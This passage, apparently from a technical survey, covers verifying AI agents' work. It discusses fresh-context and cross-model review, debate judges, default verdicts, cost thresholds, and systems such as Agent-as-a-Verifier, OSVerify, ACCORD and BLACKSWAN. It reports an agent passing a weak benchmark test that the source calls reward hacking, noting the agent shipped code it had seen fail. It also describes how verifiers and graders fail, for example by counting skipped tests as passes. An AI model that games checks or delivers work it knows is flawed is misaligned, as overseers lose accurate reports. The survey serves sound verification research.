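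The fresh session's lead of 1.5 F1 points over the original conversation is well within the noise, and its reviewer didn't see the request. The sub-agent did see it, so its result is the closest to the test Anchan and Sen want, and it scored lower than the reviewer in the original conversation. Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), recommended a new session as the fix for models that approve their own work. The evidence still supports only its narrower claim that a fresh review beats a second review in the same conversation.

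The data are too weak to rule out a benefit. Song discarded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. In another run, 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, but the automatic scoring looked for Korean keywords, so it may have missed correct findings. A fresh context is still a sensible default because it takes little effort and the self-attribution bias is a good reason to use one. However, nobody has shown how much it lowers the false accept rate.

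Checking in a fresh context can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models each answer questions about medical images from five datasets, then check their own answers in a fresh context. The models accepted between 68% and 76% of their wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

Jin and colleagues also report that the odds of a verifier error were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong. This ratio measures only the verifier's tendency to accept answers, so it doesn't prove that the verifier inherits the generator's failures. For example, a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers and rejects 4% of correct ones has error odds of 0.7/0.3 on wrong answers and 0.04/0.96 on correct ones, which gives a ratio of 56 no matter which model wrote the answers.

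The evidence for overlap comes from a different experiment, in which each of the six models judged every wrong answer from all six without knowing which model had written it, for a total of 122,364 judgments. Even after adjustment for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were, every model's odds of accepting an error were higher when the error was its own, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5. A verifier that accepts 60% of other models' errors would therefore accept roughly 78% to 93% of its own, which corresponds to an overlap r of about 0.4 to 0.8.

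Some of this is ordinary self-preference, because the models also favored their own correct answers. On a sample with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, they favored their own wrong answers by an average of 7 points more than their own correct ones (95% interval 2 to 12). This difference varied so much between models that none of the six showed a significant effect on its own after correction for multiple tests.

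Having the model solve the question again without seeing the proposed answer barely helped. Only 8% of the wrong answers became correct, while 76% of the new answers repeated the old error or were compatible with it. These are small models on a specialized task, so a frontier model checking code may do much better. But a new session won't help any model that lacks an ability the task requires, which here was reading the scan.

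A fresh session helps more when the builder gives it something the generator didn't have. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists four such advantages: several attempts to compare, a narrower job, evidence gathered for a particular claim, and checklists drawn from past failures. Jin and colleagues tried the first. When a second solution disagreed with the accepted answer, the model turned the disagreement into a neutral question about the image, then answered it without seeing either solution. This check rejected 24% of the wrong answers that had been accepted, but also 12% of the correct ones. The ratio of correct to wrong answers among those still accepted would rise by only about 16%, and the check requires several extra model calls.

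### A model from another family

There is better evidence for using a verifier from another model family. In Lu and colleagues' study, verifiers added most when they checked answers from a different family, less within their own family, and least on their own answers. The gain was smaller when the two models' solutions were more similar. Models that were better at solving problems had higher false accept rates on their own answers, but slightly lower ones on other families' answers. Upgrading a model that checks its own answers may therefore improve the answers but make the model worse at verifying them.

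One possible reason is that newer models have already checked their own solutions. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. The remaining errors are those that the model's own checks missed. This is a correlation across four model families, so other differences between them could explain it.

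In an earlier version of the medical study, which used some older models, replacing self-checking with verifiers from other models cut the false accept rate by roughly 12% to 20% across tasks, but total errors fell by only 2% to 5%. The other models probably also rejected more correct answers, which averages can hide.

Song's results show why the replacement also has to be a capable model. GPT-5.4 had the best scores, though not significantly better than Claude in a fresh session, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing its own conversation. Pairing one fresh Claude review with one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7% of the planted errors, against 42.7% for two Claude reviews. But two GPT-5.4 reviews found about 52%, not significantly fewer than the mixed pair, so much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. (A panel of different models can still have correlated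 errors, which the section on combining verdicts covers.)

The best reviewer also depended on the type of work. On documents, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% with the request in view, and Claude in a fresh session scored 24.5%. On code, Claude was slightly ahead, 40.7% to 37.2%. Reviewers from other model families also raised false alarms, reporting that features or tools in the work didn't exist when the reviewers just didn't know about them. A builder can prevent some of these by giving the reviewer the relevant documentation.

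### A verifier that gathers its own evidence

The most thorough design in the recent literature is Agent-as-a-Verifier, the system from the first section that checks the files an agent leaves behind. Sun and colleagues divide the work among six model roles and an ordinary program:

1. One role breaks the agent's account of its work into separate claims.
2. Another turns the task into conditions that the result must meet. It sees the task and basic information about the starting files, but nothing that the agent did, so the agent can't narrow the goal to "the provided tests pass".
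3. A critic attacks the conditions. It looks for a wrong result that would meet them all, or a correct result that would fail one.
4. For each condition, one role proposes a check, another runs it, and another decides whether the check was adequate.
5. The program combines the outcomes by fixed rules. No model can award a pass, and a violated requirement counts against the work only if the evidence is conclusive.

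The system can also run while the agent is still working and send it counterexamples. Sun and colleagues tested this on research-level mathematics (FrontierMath), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) and constructing inputs that crash vulnerable software (CyberGym).

| Benchmark | Tasks | Plain agent | With the verifier | Solved only with the verifier | Solved only without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
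| FrontierMath | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

Each agent attempted each task once, so the individual rows are noisy, but 30 tasks against 9 across all three benchmarks is unlikely to be luck. The verifier used the same model as the agent, so evidence can make up for a lot of overlap between the two. On one mathematics problem, both agents first gave the same wrong value, which differed from the correct one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for a numerical test to detect. The verifier showed analytically that the value was wrong, and the agent then corrected it.

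The drawback is that running the verifier alongside the agent took about ten times as long. In the earlier experiment on choosing among finished attempts, an attempt took about three minutes and cost two cents, while checking it took tens of minutes. The plain agents didn't get the extra time to try again or test more, so any kind of additional work might have produced some of the improvement. The design suits jobs in which a wrong result has serious consequences and nobody is waiting for the answer.

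The verifier still accepts some wrong work and rejects some good work. In that selection experiment, it failed on six of the 36 tasks where the choice mattered. In two, it checked the result against files that the agent had produced. For example, one agent had repaired a database badly, and the verifier treated the repaired version as correct. In another two, it rejected the only good attempt because it read a requirement too literally. One of these tasks named three Python libraries, and the verifier objected to a program that also imported `sys`, which is part of Python's standard library. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive checks. Using a stronger model in every role fixed some errors in handling evidence, but the stronger model made the same mistakes on the database and the `sys` import.

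The evidence also has to settle the question. Jin and colleagues asked models questions such as whether a marked region lay to the left or right of an image's center. The models gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts with no extra information, 57% when told the region's horizontal position, which answers the question, and 44% when told its vertical position, which is true but irrelevant. Since 57% is low for a question whose answer is in the prompt, the result suggests that small models are poor at using evidence even when they are given it.

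### What to show the verifier

A verifier needs to see the work and normally the task as well. Without the task, it can find contradictions and false statements but can't tell when well-made work does the wrong thing. Song found that withholding the request raised F1 by 2 to 3 points for the two Gemini reviewers and made no difference to GPT-5.4. Song didn't test these differences for significance, and the gain for the weakest reviewer shrinks to about 1 point if failed sessions count as zero. These results don't justify hiding the task from a verifier.

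It is harder to decide whether the verifier should see the generator's reasoning. The reasoning can show where a mistake entered, but it can also lead the verifier to the same conclusion. None of these experiments isolates its effect in a fresh context. A reasonable compromise is to have the verifier write down what a correct result must satisfy before it reads the generator's account, as Agent-as-a-Verifier does. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested a milder version, in which a model planned checking questions while it could see its response. Compared with checking the response directly, this raised recall from 55% to 59% with no loss of specificity, and six of the eight models gained more from their later corrections.

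### Showing a judge both sides

Another option is to have two agents argue for opposite answers and show the exchange to a judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. In experiments before 2025, debate helped mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters had no such text, judges did about as well answering the question directly.

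Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three short turns each. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser instead argued for one answer, sometimes the false one, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

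Debate therefore corrected some mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.068). A builder can't assume that adding a debate makes a model judge more accurate, even with stronger debaters.

Debate may still be safer than listening to one agent. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o judged claims about Covid and the climate. A single adviser helped more than a debate when the adviser was right, but a confidently wrong adviser made the judge much less accurate. Debates changed the judge's accuracy less. An ordinary verifier that reads the generator's justification is like a judge with one adviser, which is another reason to be careful about showing the verifier that justification.

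A judge can also replace voting at the end of a discussion among agents. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) found that this gave the highest accuracy on multiple-choice questions, particularly with small models such as Phi-4. The benefit was smaller for legal and multi-step tasks, and when the debaters were stronger. Since the judge was a strong model, some of the gain may come from the judge's own knowledge. Before using a debate, a builder should compare its accuracy with that of the judge answering alone.

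### What tests and proof checkers leave unchecked

A program's verdict doesn't depend on how persuasive the work is, but it covers only what somebody thought to check. Sun and colleagues found an example in Terminal-Bench, where the task was to write a fast function that finds the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and a matching eigenvector. The benchmark's two correctness tests started from the same random seed, so they tried only one matrix of each size. Its speed test generated 100 more of each size but didn't check the answers.

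One agent's function passed with full marks. The verifier then tried 4,083 matrices and found one that the function got wrong, because a rounding error had turned part of the eigenvector into zero. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploited the test. It might equally be an ordinary bug, since the matrix mixed numbers around 10²³ with numbers below 1. But the agent had seen a similar failure in its own stress test and delivered the function anyway.

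When a model writes both a verifier program and its tests, it can build the same assumption into both, as happened in *VerifierBench*. Trying more wrong solutions doesn't expose the fault, because the verifier may reject them for the wrong reason. The useful test is a correct solution that looks as different as possible from the expected one, preferably written by someone who hasn't seen the verifier.

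Proof checkers have a similar weakness, since they can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a team wants to prove that a sorting function works, and states formally that its output is always in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the statement also has to require that the output contains exactly the input items.

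Smaller details of the language can also change a statement's meaning. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing a number by zero gives zero. A statement that looks like the textbook version may therefore be false, or easier to prove than the original. If a theorem's conditions contradict each other, anything follows from them, and the checker will accept a proof even though the theorem applies to no real case.

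A builder can catch some of these faults by proving that at least one example meets the formal statement's conditions, that known correct cases satisfy the statement, and that known wrong ones, such as the function that returns an empty list, do not. Somebody who understands the original problem should then read the statement without looking at the proof. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so reading it takes much less work than checking the whole proof by hand.

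## Choosing the default verdict when the evidence is unclear

A check often ends without showing that the work is right or that it is wrong. Suppose an agent wants to delete a customer record as a duplicate. The verifier finds another record with the same name and address, but the phone numbers differ. Whoever designs the system has to decide:

- whether the verifier looks for evidence that the deletion is right or for evidence that it is wrong
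- which verdict stands when the verifier has looked and the evidence settles nothing
- what happens when the verifier couldn't look, for example because the database timed out

A verifier's default verdict applies only when the evidence settles nothing. Under default refutation, a claim counts as refuted unless the verifier can positively confirm it. Under default acceptance, a claim stands unless the verifier can show that it is wrong. The choice of default is separate from how hard the verifier searches for faults, since a verifier can search hard and still accept the work when it finds none. People often confuse the two, for instance by calling a verifier "adversarial" without saying which they mean.

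The goal an agent is given affects what it finds. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite goals. The agent told to find a link between vitamin D and fewer symptoms of depression reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for each extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower). The agent told to find no link reported no significant link.

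Fa and Culjak present these results as conflicting, but the second agent's interval includes the first agent's estimate. In the same units, the interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 higher. The second agent failed to find a link, which does not show that there is none. Fa and Culjak recommend that agents search for ways a claim could fail. They also propose that, by default, an agent's claim in an empirical science remains a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

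### The cost threshold

As an invented example, suppose a verifier sorts 400 pieces of work into three groups, and people then establish which pieces are correct.

| Verifier's finding | Correct work | Wrong work |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 180 | 8 |
| Refuted | 12 | 112 |
| Unclear | 48 | 40 |

The verifier does the same checking under either default. With default acceptance, the system accepts 95% of correct work and 30% of wrong work, and 83% of what it accepts is correct. With default refutation, it accepts 75% of correct work and 5% of wrong work, and 96% of what it accepts is correct.

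The better default depends on what each mistake costs. Let A be the cost of a false accept, R the cost of a false reject, and q the chance that an unclear piece of work is correct. Accepting the piece costs (1 − q)A on average, and rejecting it costs qR. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

q > A / (A + R)

The section on how much a verifier can add uses this same threshold for allowing another attempt, with c equal to A/R. In the table, 48 of the 88 unclear pieces are correct, so q is 55%. Accepting by default is better only if a false accept does less than 1.2 times as much harm as a false reject.

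The builder has to estimate q for the unclear pieces, since it can differ from the base rate. The odds that an unclear piece is correct are the base-rate odds times the share of correct work that comes out unclear, divided by the share of wrong work that does. Here they are 1.5 × 0.20/0.25, or 1.2. If a verifier can nearly always confirm correct work, an unclear result is evidence that the work is wrong.

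In the duplicate record example, the system should refute by default. Suppose 90% of the agent's proposed deletions are right, and the check comes out unclear for 10% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. An unclear deletion then has a 75% chance of being right. If restoring a wrongly deleted record takes an hour and leaving a duplicate in place wastes four minutes, a deletion is worth accepting only if its chance of being right is at least 60/64, or about 94%. The system should therefore reject an unclear deletion even though it is probably right, because accepting it would waste 15 minutes on average, compared with three for rejecting it.

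Default acceptance suits the search for a proof of an open problem. Suppose 5% of candidate proofs are correct, and the check is unclear equally often for correct and wrong ones. Then q, the chance that a proof with an unclear check is correct, is also 5%. Passing on a wrong proof wastes an hour of an expert's time, while rejecting a correct one loses something worth 100 hours. The threshold for acceptance is therefore 1/101, or about 1%, so the system should pass the proof on even though it is 95% likely to be wrong.

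The harm done by a false accept or a false reject depends on the rest of the system. If the generator can try again, a false reject only leads to another attempt. If a person reads the result before anyone uses it, a false accept may only waste that person's time. The same verifier can therefore need to accept unclear cases by default when it screens drafts, but reject them by default just before a payment.

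### Returning no verdict

A verifier can also abstain and pass the work to a person. If the person takes time H and always decides correctly, asking is worthwhile when H is less than both (1 − q)A and qR. The system should therefore accept if q is above 1 − H/A, reject if q is below H/R, and ask in between. If a person needs two minutes to check a possible duplicate, the system should accept above 97%, reject below 50% and ask about the rest. The unclear deletion, at 75%, should go to a person. In the proof example, abstaining changes nothing, because an expert already reads every accepted proof.

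*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a system with this kind of third status, in which agents translate mathematical results into formal theorems. Every theorem starts as "unverified" and becomes "verified" only after passing a set of checks. If a theorem fails, an agent repairs easy faults, such as a missing premise or a wrong sign, and reruns the checks. Harder faults go into a file for human review. The stage can't finish until every equation is either verified or in that file, which prevents the system from passing an unresolved theorem as verified or losing track of it. This protection depends on people working through the file and on later agents reading the status.

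With only two verdicts, a verifier has to treat a valid proof it can't verify as if it were refuted, as happened in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026). Its verifier gives every step of a proof a conservative status at the start, then tries to justify the steps that remain open. On a curated set of difficult proofs, it rejected all the invalid ones but also failed to verify three valid ones. It failed on those three because it lacked their fields' conventions, which leave certain properties of some mathematical objects unstated, so "unverified" would describe the proofs better than "refuted".

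### Limiting false rejects

The cost threshold is often hard to use because nobody can quantify the harm of losing a discovery. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead limit the false reject rate, then try to reject as much wrong work as possible within that limit. They call this one-sided verification.

The aim is to save experts' time. If accepted accuracy, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, is 10%, an expert has to read an average of ten accepted solutions for each correct one. In general, this average is one divided by accepted accuracy.

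The OSVerify system separates finding possible errors from deciding whether they are real. One agent, the proposer, splits a solution into two parts and each part into two more. It lists possible errors in the whole solution and in every part, always with the full text in view. A second agent, the validator, examines one proposed error at a time and labels it "not real", "minor" or "substantial". The validator judges each error 16 times, and the solution's score is the largest number of "substantial" votes that any one error receives. The system rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold.

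OSVerify tries to refute a solution but accepts it by default. Nie and colleagues tell the validator that rejecting a good solution is worse than accepting a bad one, and to treat any error it can't verify as not real. The instructions also vary by task. On olympiad problems, a missing argument that the proof needs is a substantial error. On research problems, a gap is minor if the solution gives a coherent route and the validator has no verified reason to think the route fails.

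The table shows the share of wrong solutions rejected with the false reject rate capped at 5%. Nie and colleagues used a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to simulate problems too hard for the verifier to solve reliably. Putnam is an American university competition, Hard2Verify contains competition-level proofs written by models, and First Proof contains research problems.

| Method | Putnam | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
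|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment of the whole solution | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| 16 judgments, with an adjustable threshold | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 90% | 83% | 62% |

A zero means that the judge rejected so many correct solutions that it could stay within the limit only by accepting everything. If 5% of the candidates on First Proof were correct and the verifier kept 95% of those, an expert would read about 14 solutions for each correct one with the 16 judgments and about 9 with OSVerify. Extra computing doesn't explain the difference, because when both methods used about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution, repeated judging rejected 41% of wrong solutions and OSVerify rejected 86%.

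Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds in these comparisons using the same solutions they reported results on, which makes every method with an adjustable threshold look better. The sets are also small. Hard2Verify has 37 correct solutions, so a 5% limit on false rejects allows only one, and one in 37 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. On Putnam, the correct solutions were official and models wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have made the two easier to tell apart. Hard2Verify doesn't have that problem, and OSVerify's advantage was smaller there.

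A further test on Putnam set the rejection threshold using 100 other correct solutions. The system could reject at most one of them, which gave 90% confidence that the false reject rate was below 5%. With this limit, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 wrong test solutions and 2 of the 50 correct ones. Repeated judging rejected none of the test solutions. It had rejected at least two of the 100 correct solutions in all 16 of its judgments, so even a rule requiring unanimity would have exceeded the limit.

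To set such a limit, a builder needs examples of work known to be correct. Even if the verifier rejects none of them, it takes 45 examples to be 90% confident that it rejects less than 5% of correct work. Where correct solutions are rare, the examples have to come from problems that people have already solved, and the verifier may behave differently on new problems.

With stronger models, OSVerify has also found errors in real papers. It reported mistakes in every one of a group of 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints, and experts confirmed them, though the main conclusions still held after revision. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, it found a major error in a manuscript on a conjecture by the mathematician Joel Kamnitzer. After a repair, three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found a second error that invalidated the proof. These cases don't measure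 false alarms, but they suggest that a rejection does much less harm when it names a specific error that the author can fix.

### Looking for reasons to stop an action

Agents that shop, send email or move money need a verdict before they act. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) pauses an agent before every action that would change something. In the paper's example, a user asks to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already contains three other items. A second agent reviews the history, looks up missing facts with read-only calls, and approves or rejects the order. After a rejection, the first agent sees the conflicting facts and proposes a new action.

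The second agent in Jiang and colleagues' system has a prompt that includes the instruction "default to APPROVE", and it rejects an action only when an observation confirms a violation. However, the paper describes the agent as approving an action only when all its checks agree, which sounds like default refutation. Readers therefore have to check a system's prompt and code, as well as its description, to know its default.

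Jiang and colleagues tested ACCORD on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. With GPT-5-mini, it raised the share of harder tasks completed from 42.0% to 62.6%. Most of the gain came from telling the main agent to explore and to inspect content before acting, which raised completion to 60.4% without a verifier. Completion fell to 40.1% with a comparison method in which the agent criticized and revised its own proposed actions without gathering new facts. This method often rejected actions because of false assumptions, so a strict default won't help if the verifier treats its own guesses as evidence.

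Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, argue that a wrong action can pass every check that asks whether it is right. Asked to split a dinner bill among the people who attended, an agent might confirm the amount and the guest list but miss a message from a guest who canceled. Their system, BLACKSWAN, checks each action in three steps:

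1. Expect: the model predicts what the action will accomplish.
2. Suspect: the model writes down up to five specific ways in which the action could be wrong, and names the part of the code that each one concerns. It can't look anything up at this point, so it can't choose its suspicions to fit the evidence.
3. Test: the model makes read-only calls and marks each suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or deferred. A single confirmed suspicion blocks the action, and the agent writes a new one.

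In the dinner example, the agent would predict that everyone who attended will owe an equal share, suspect that the invitation lists someone who didn't come, and then search the messages. When an action would end the task, the agent uses the second step to check which parts of the task are unfinished.

The table shows the share of AppWorld's 417 harder tasks completed by the model Qwen3.5-27B, with and without its extended reasoning mode.

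| System | With reasoning mode | Without |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| ACCORD | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| BLACKSWAN | 84.7% | 81.5% |

The gap between the two verifiers is probably smaller than it looks. Oh and colleagues had to rebuild ACCORD from its description because its code wasn't public, and Jiang and colleagues had reported 69.8% with the same model. The prompts in this comparison also had only one worked example. With three examples and no reasoning mode, ACCORD reached about 69%, while BLACKSWAN's results changed little.

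A more useful experiment varied two parts of BLACKSWAN separately. The first was whether the verifier looked for ways the action could be wrong or for conditions the action needed to meet. The second was whether the verifier wrote these down before gathering evidence or formed them as it went along.

| | Written down in advance | Formed during the check |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for refutation | 81.6% | 72.7% |
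| Looks for confirmation | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for refutation added 5.6 points when the verifier wrote down its suspicions first, but made almost no difference otherwise. Oh and colleagues give no margins of error for these four results. In the main comparison, BLACKSWAN's score without the reasoning mode had a standard deviation of 2.9 points over three runs, so the 5.6-point gain could be partly noise. The 8.9-point gain from writing down suspicions first is more convincing.

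Comparing BLACKSWAN with ACCORD doesn't test default refutation, because both let the action run when the evidence is inconclusive. Oh and colleagues describe the difference as one of burden of proof, since BLACKSWAN has to investigate every suspicion before the action can run, which leads to more investigation. In 53.1% of ACCORD's failures, the verifier never looked in the app where the mistake was, compared with 11.3% of BLACKSWAN's.

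Blocking every deferred suspicion would turn BLACKSWAN into a test of default refutation, but the agent might then do very little. Some suspicions, such as a possible network failure during a payment, can't be settled until the action runs. A workable version would need to separate these suspicions from questions that another look-up or the user could answer. If the user's instructions are ambiguous, the same suspicion can recur after every redraft, and Oh and colleagues suggest treating that as a signal to ask the user.

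BLACKSWAN rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, against 8.4% for ACCORD. It can reject so many because the agent gets to redraft, so a false reject mostly just adds computing. On three of the four models in the cost comparison, BLACKSWAN completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as the agent without a verifier, but at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. The gain was smaller on the fourth model, which already completed 77.5% of tasks.

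The difference was especially clear on the action that ends a task, which is the last chance to notice something unfinished. BLACKSWAN rejected this action in 20.7% of the tasks that eventually failed and 2.9% of those that succeeded. ACCORD's figures were 1.8% and 4.1%. A task counts as a success if a justified rejection led the agent to fix it, so these aren't false accept and false reject rates. BLACKSWAN also left fewer required changes undone, 16.1 per 100 tasks compared with 24.9 for ACCORD. BLACKSWAN's explicit question about unfinished work may explain part of that gap.

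### Reports that have to survive a test

Default refutation suits security reports because a false report wastes other people's time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes how teams of agents meant to avoid false reports spent a month searching for defects in security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard.

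For each candidate defect, some agents argue that it is real while others try to disprove it. In the first round, the opposing agents do not see the supporting agents' reasoning. The system then runs code to try to reproduce the defect, and a model from another family criticizes the finding. The system never reports a security finding that no test has confirmed, however good the arguments for it. After looking for both support and refutation, it treats a finding as refuted if the evidence is still unclear.

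The agents eliminated about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. In two later campaigns that used the final procedure, they eliminated 25 of 30. Four of the surviving findings received entries in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, one of which was under embargo when Agarwal wrote.

The requirement for a test came from an early campaign in which agents wrongly reported a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They believed an attacker could decrypt messages by sending altered copies and watching how the software responded. Ten dedicated reviewers, including one running on a stronger model, all confirmed the flaw. Another agent with a fresh context then compiled the library and ran three test cases. The responses that should have differed were identical, so the attack couldn't work. The reviewers had all assumed that a correctly formatted message would yield the real key,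 but the altered messages don't yield it.

The opposite mistake happened with lcms2, a color management library. Reviewers unanimously rejected a report of an overflow because the smallest file known to trigger it was 174 megabytes, and they saw no plausible way for an attacker to deliver it. An agent with a different assignment later found a 4.8-kilobyte trigger, and the flaw became one of the four catalogued vulnerabilities. The reviewers had assumed that the smallest trigger found so far was the smallest that existed, so they treated an inconclusive search as a refutation. The system could not correct this automatically, and the finding was kept only because a person overrode the rejection.

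Agarwal's figures don't show how accurate the procedure is. A system that rejected every candidate would have eliminated 100%, and nobody established how many of the roughly 135 eliminated candidates were real. Agarwal sorted most of the results into the four stages afterwards, changed the rules during the work, and ran no experiments with individual parts removed. The two cases are better evidence than the percentages. One is a false accept that a default requiring a test would have prevented, and the other is a false reject that a strict default made easier.

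None of these systems cleanly compares default refutation with default acceptance. BLACKSWAN's experiment changes the search, and Agarwal compares no alternatives. OSVerify's adjustable threshold comes closest, since it changes how much support an objection needs before the system rejects a solution. But it doesn't separate solutions the verifier confirmed from those for which it found no evidence either way.

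A builder can compare the two defaults using a log that records "confirmed", "refuted" and "unclear" separately, like the table of 400 items. If the verifier is a final check and ground truth is available for a sample, the builder can apply both defaults to the same verdicts without running any model again. If a rejection leads to another attempt, the default also changes what the generator does next, so the builder has to run the system once with each default.

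### When the check itself fails

A crashed check is usually weak evidence of whether the work is correct. If checks crash equally often on correct and wrong work, the chance that the work is correct stays at the base rate, so it makes sense to run the check again. If it keeps crashing, the system still needs a rule for choosing the verdict.

The table uses the generator from earlier sections, which is right 40% of the time, and a verifier that accepts 90% of correct work. One check in ten crashes, whether or not the work is correct. The last two columns show the share of accepted work that is correct for verifiers with false accept rates of 20% and 3% when they run properly.

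| What a crash counts as | Accuracy, 20% false accepts | Accuracy, 3% false accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the check runs again | 75% | 95% |
| Rejection | 75% | 95% |
| Acceptance | 68% | 83% |

Counting verifier crashes as rejections doesn't change the accuracy of accepted work, but it discards a tenth of the work that would have passed. Counting them as acceptances degrades the better verifier most, raising its false accept rate from 3% to almost 13%.

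A check that crashes or times out can still be evidence about the work. Code with an endless loop will make its tests time out, so a timeout can be evidence against the code. A long but correct proof might exceed the model's context window, in which case unfinished checks would be more common on good work. Labeling a sample of the work with unfinished checks shows whether it is mostly correct or incorrect.

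Software can treat a failure as an acceptance even if nobody chose that rule, as when the Terminal-Bench graders counted skipped tests as passes. Designs that accept an answer unless they find a problem need particular care. OSVerify passes a solution if the proposer lists no errors, and BLACKSWAN runs an action if the model lists no suspicions. If a crash in either system produced an empty list, it would look the same as a clean result. Such systems should require an explicit statement that the search finished and found nothing.

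A system also needs a rule for what to do when attempts run out. ACCORD stops blocking actions once it reaches a set number of rejections. BLACKSWAN allows three redrafts of a blocked action and then runs the last one, even if a confirmed suspicion about it remains unresolved. Letting the action through keeps a simulated task moving, and a wrong action in a benchmark does no lasting harm. But if a real payment or deletion has failed every check, the system should refer it to the user before running it.

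## Combining the verdicts of several verifiers

Having several verifiers check the same work and vote on the result may reduce errors. The main theoretical argument for this is the Condorcet jury theorem, which goes back to a 1785 essay by the Marquis de Condorcet. The theorem assumes that a group chooses between two options by majority vote, that every member has the same probability of being right, above 50%, and that the members' mistakes are independent. Under these assumptions, among groups with an odd number of members, larger groups are more accurate, and accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. For example, if each judge is right 80% of the time, the majority vote is right 90% of the time with three judges and 98% of the time with nine.

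Judges are independent in this sense if, once it is known whether a piece of work is correct, one judge's verdict doesn't help predict another's. Two good judges will often agree even if they are independent, but judges who tend to fail on the same pieces of work are not independent.

Even when judges make independent mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best judge if they differ in quality. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. All three are right in 32.4% of cases, only the strong judge and one weak judge in 43.2%, and only the two weak judges in 3.6%. The majority is therefore right in 79.2% of cases, compared with 90% for the strong judge alone.

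### Majority, unanimity and veto

A verifier has two error rates, so the theorem applies separately to correct and wrong work. A majority vote of similar verifiers lowers the false accept rate only if each one accepts wrong work less than half the time. The table compares rules for combining the verdicts of three independent verifiers, first with the rates from earlier sections (t = 0.9, f = 0.2) and then with those of a lenient verifier (t = 0.96, f = 0.75).

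| Rule | Usual verifier: correct work accepted | Usual verifier: wrong work accepted | Lenient verifier: correct work accepted | Lenient verifier: wrong work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier alone | 90% | 20% | 96% | 75% |
| One acceptance is enough | 99.9% | 49% | 99.99% | 98% |
| Majority | 97% | 10% | 99.5% | 84% |
| Unanimity | 73% | 0.8% | 88% | 42% |

Requiring unanimity lets any single verifier reject an answer. Suppose a generator is right 40% of the time, and each verifier independently accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Then 75% of accepted answers are correct with one verifier, 86% with a majority vote of three, and 98% when all three must accept. Unanimity also rejects 27% of correct answers, but this matters little if the generator can try again.

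With the lenient verifier, a majority vote does worse than a single verifier. It accepts 84% of wrong work instead of 75%, and the share of accepted work that is correct falls from 46% to 44%. Requiring a unanimous vote raises that share to 58%.

### Weighting verdicts by reliability

If a builder knows each verifier's error rates, there is a better rule than counting votes. As an earlier section showed, an acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is correct, which start at p/(1 − p), by t/f. In the same way, a rejection multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

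log-odds that the work is correct = log(p/(1 − p)) + log(t/f) for each acceptance + log((1 − t)/(1 − f)) for each rejection

Each verifier has its own t and f. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give the same formula and note that it is optimal when the verifiers are independent. The system accepts the work if the total is above zero. If a false accept costs A and a false reject costs R, the threshold becomes log(A/R), which is another form of the cost threshold from the previous section.

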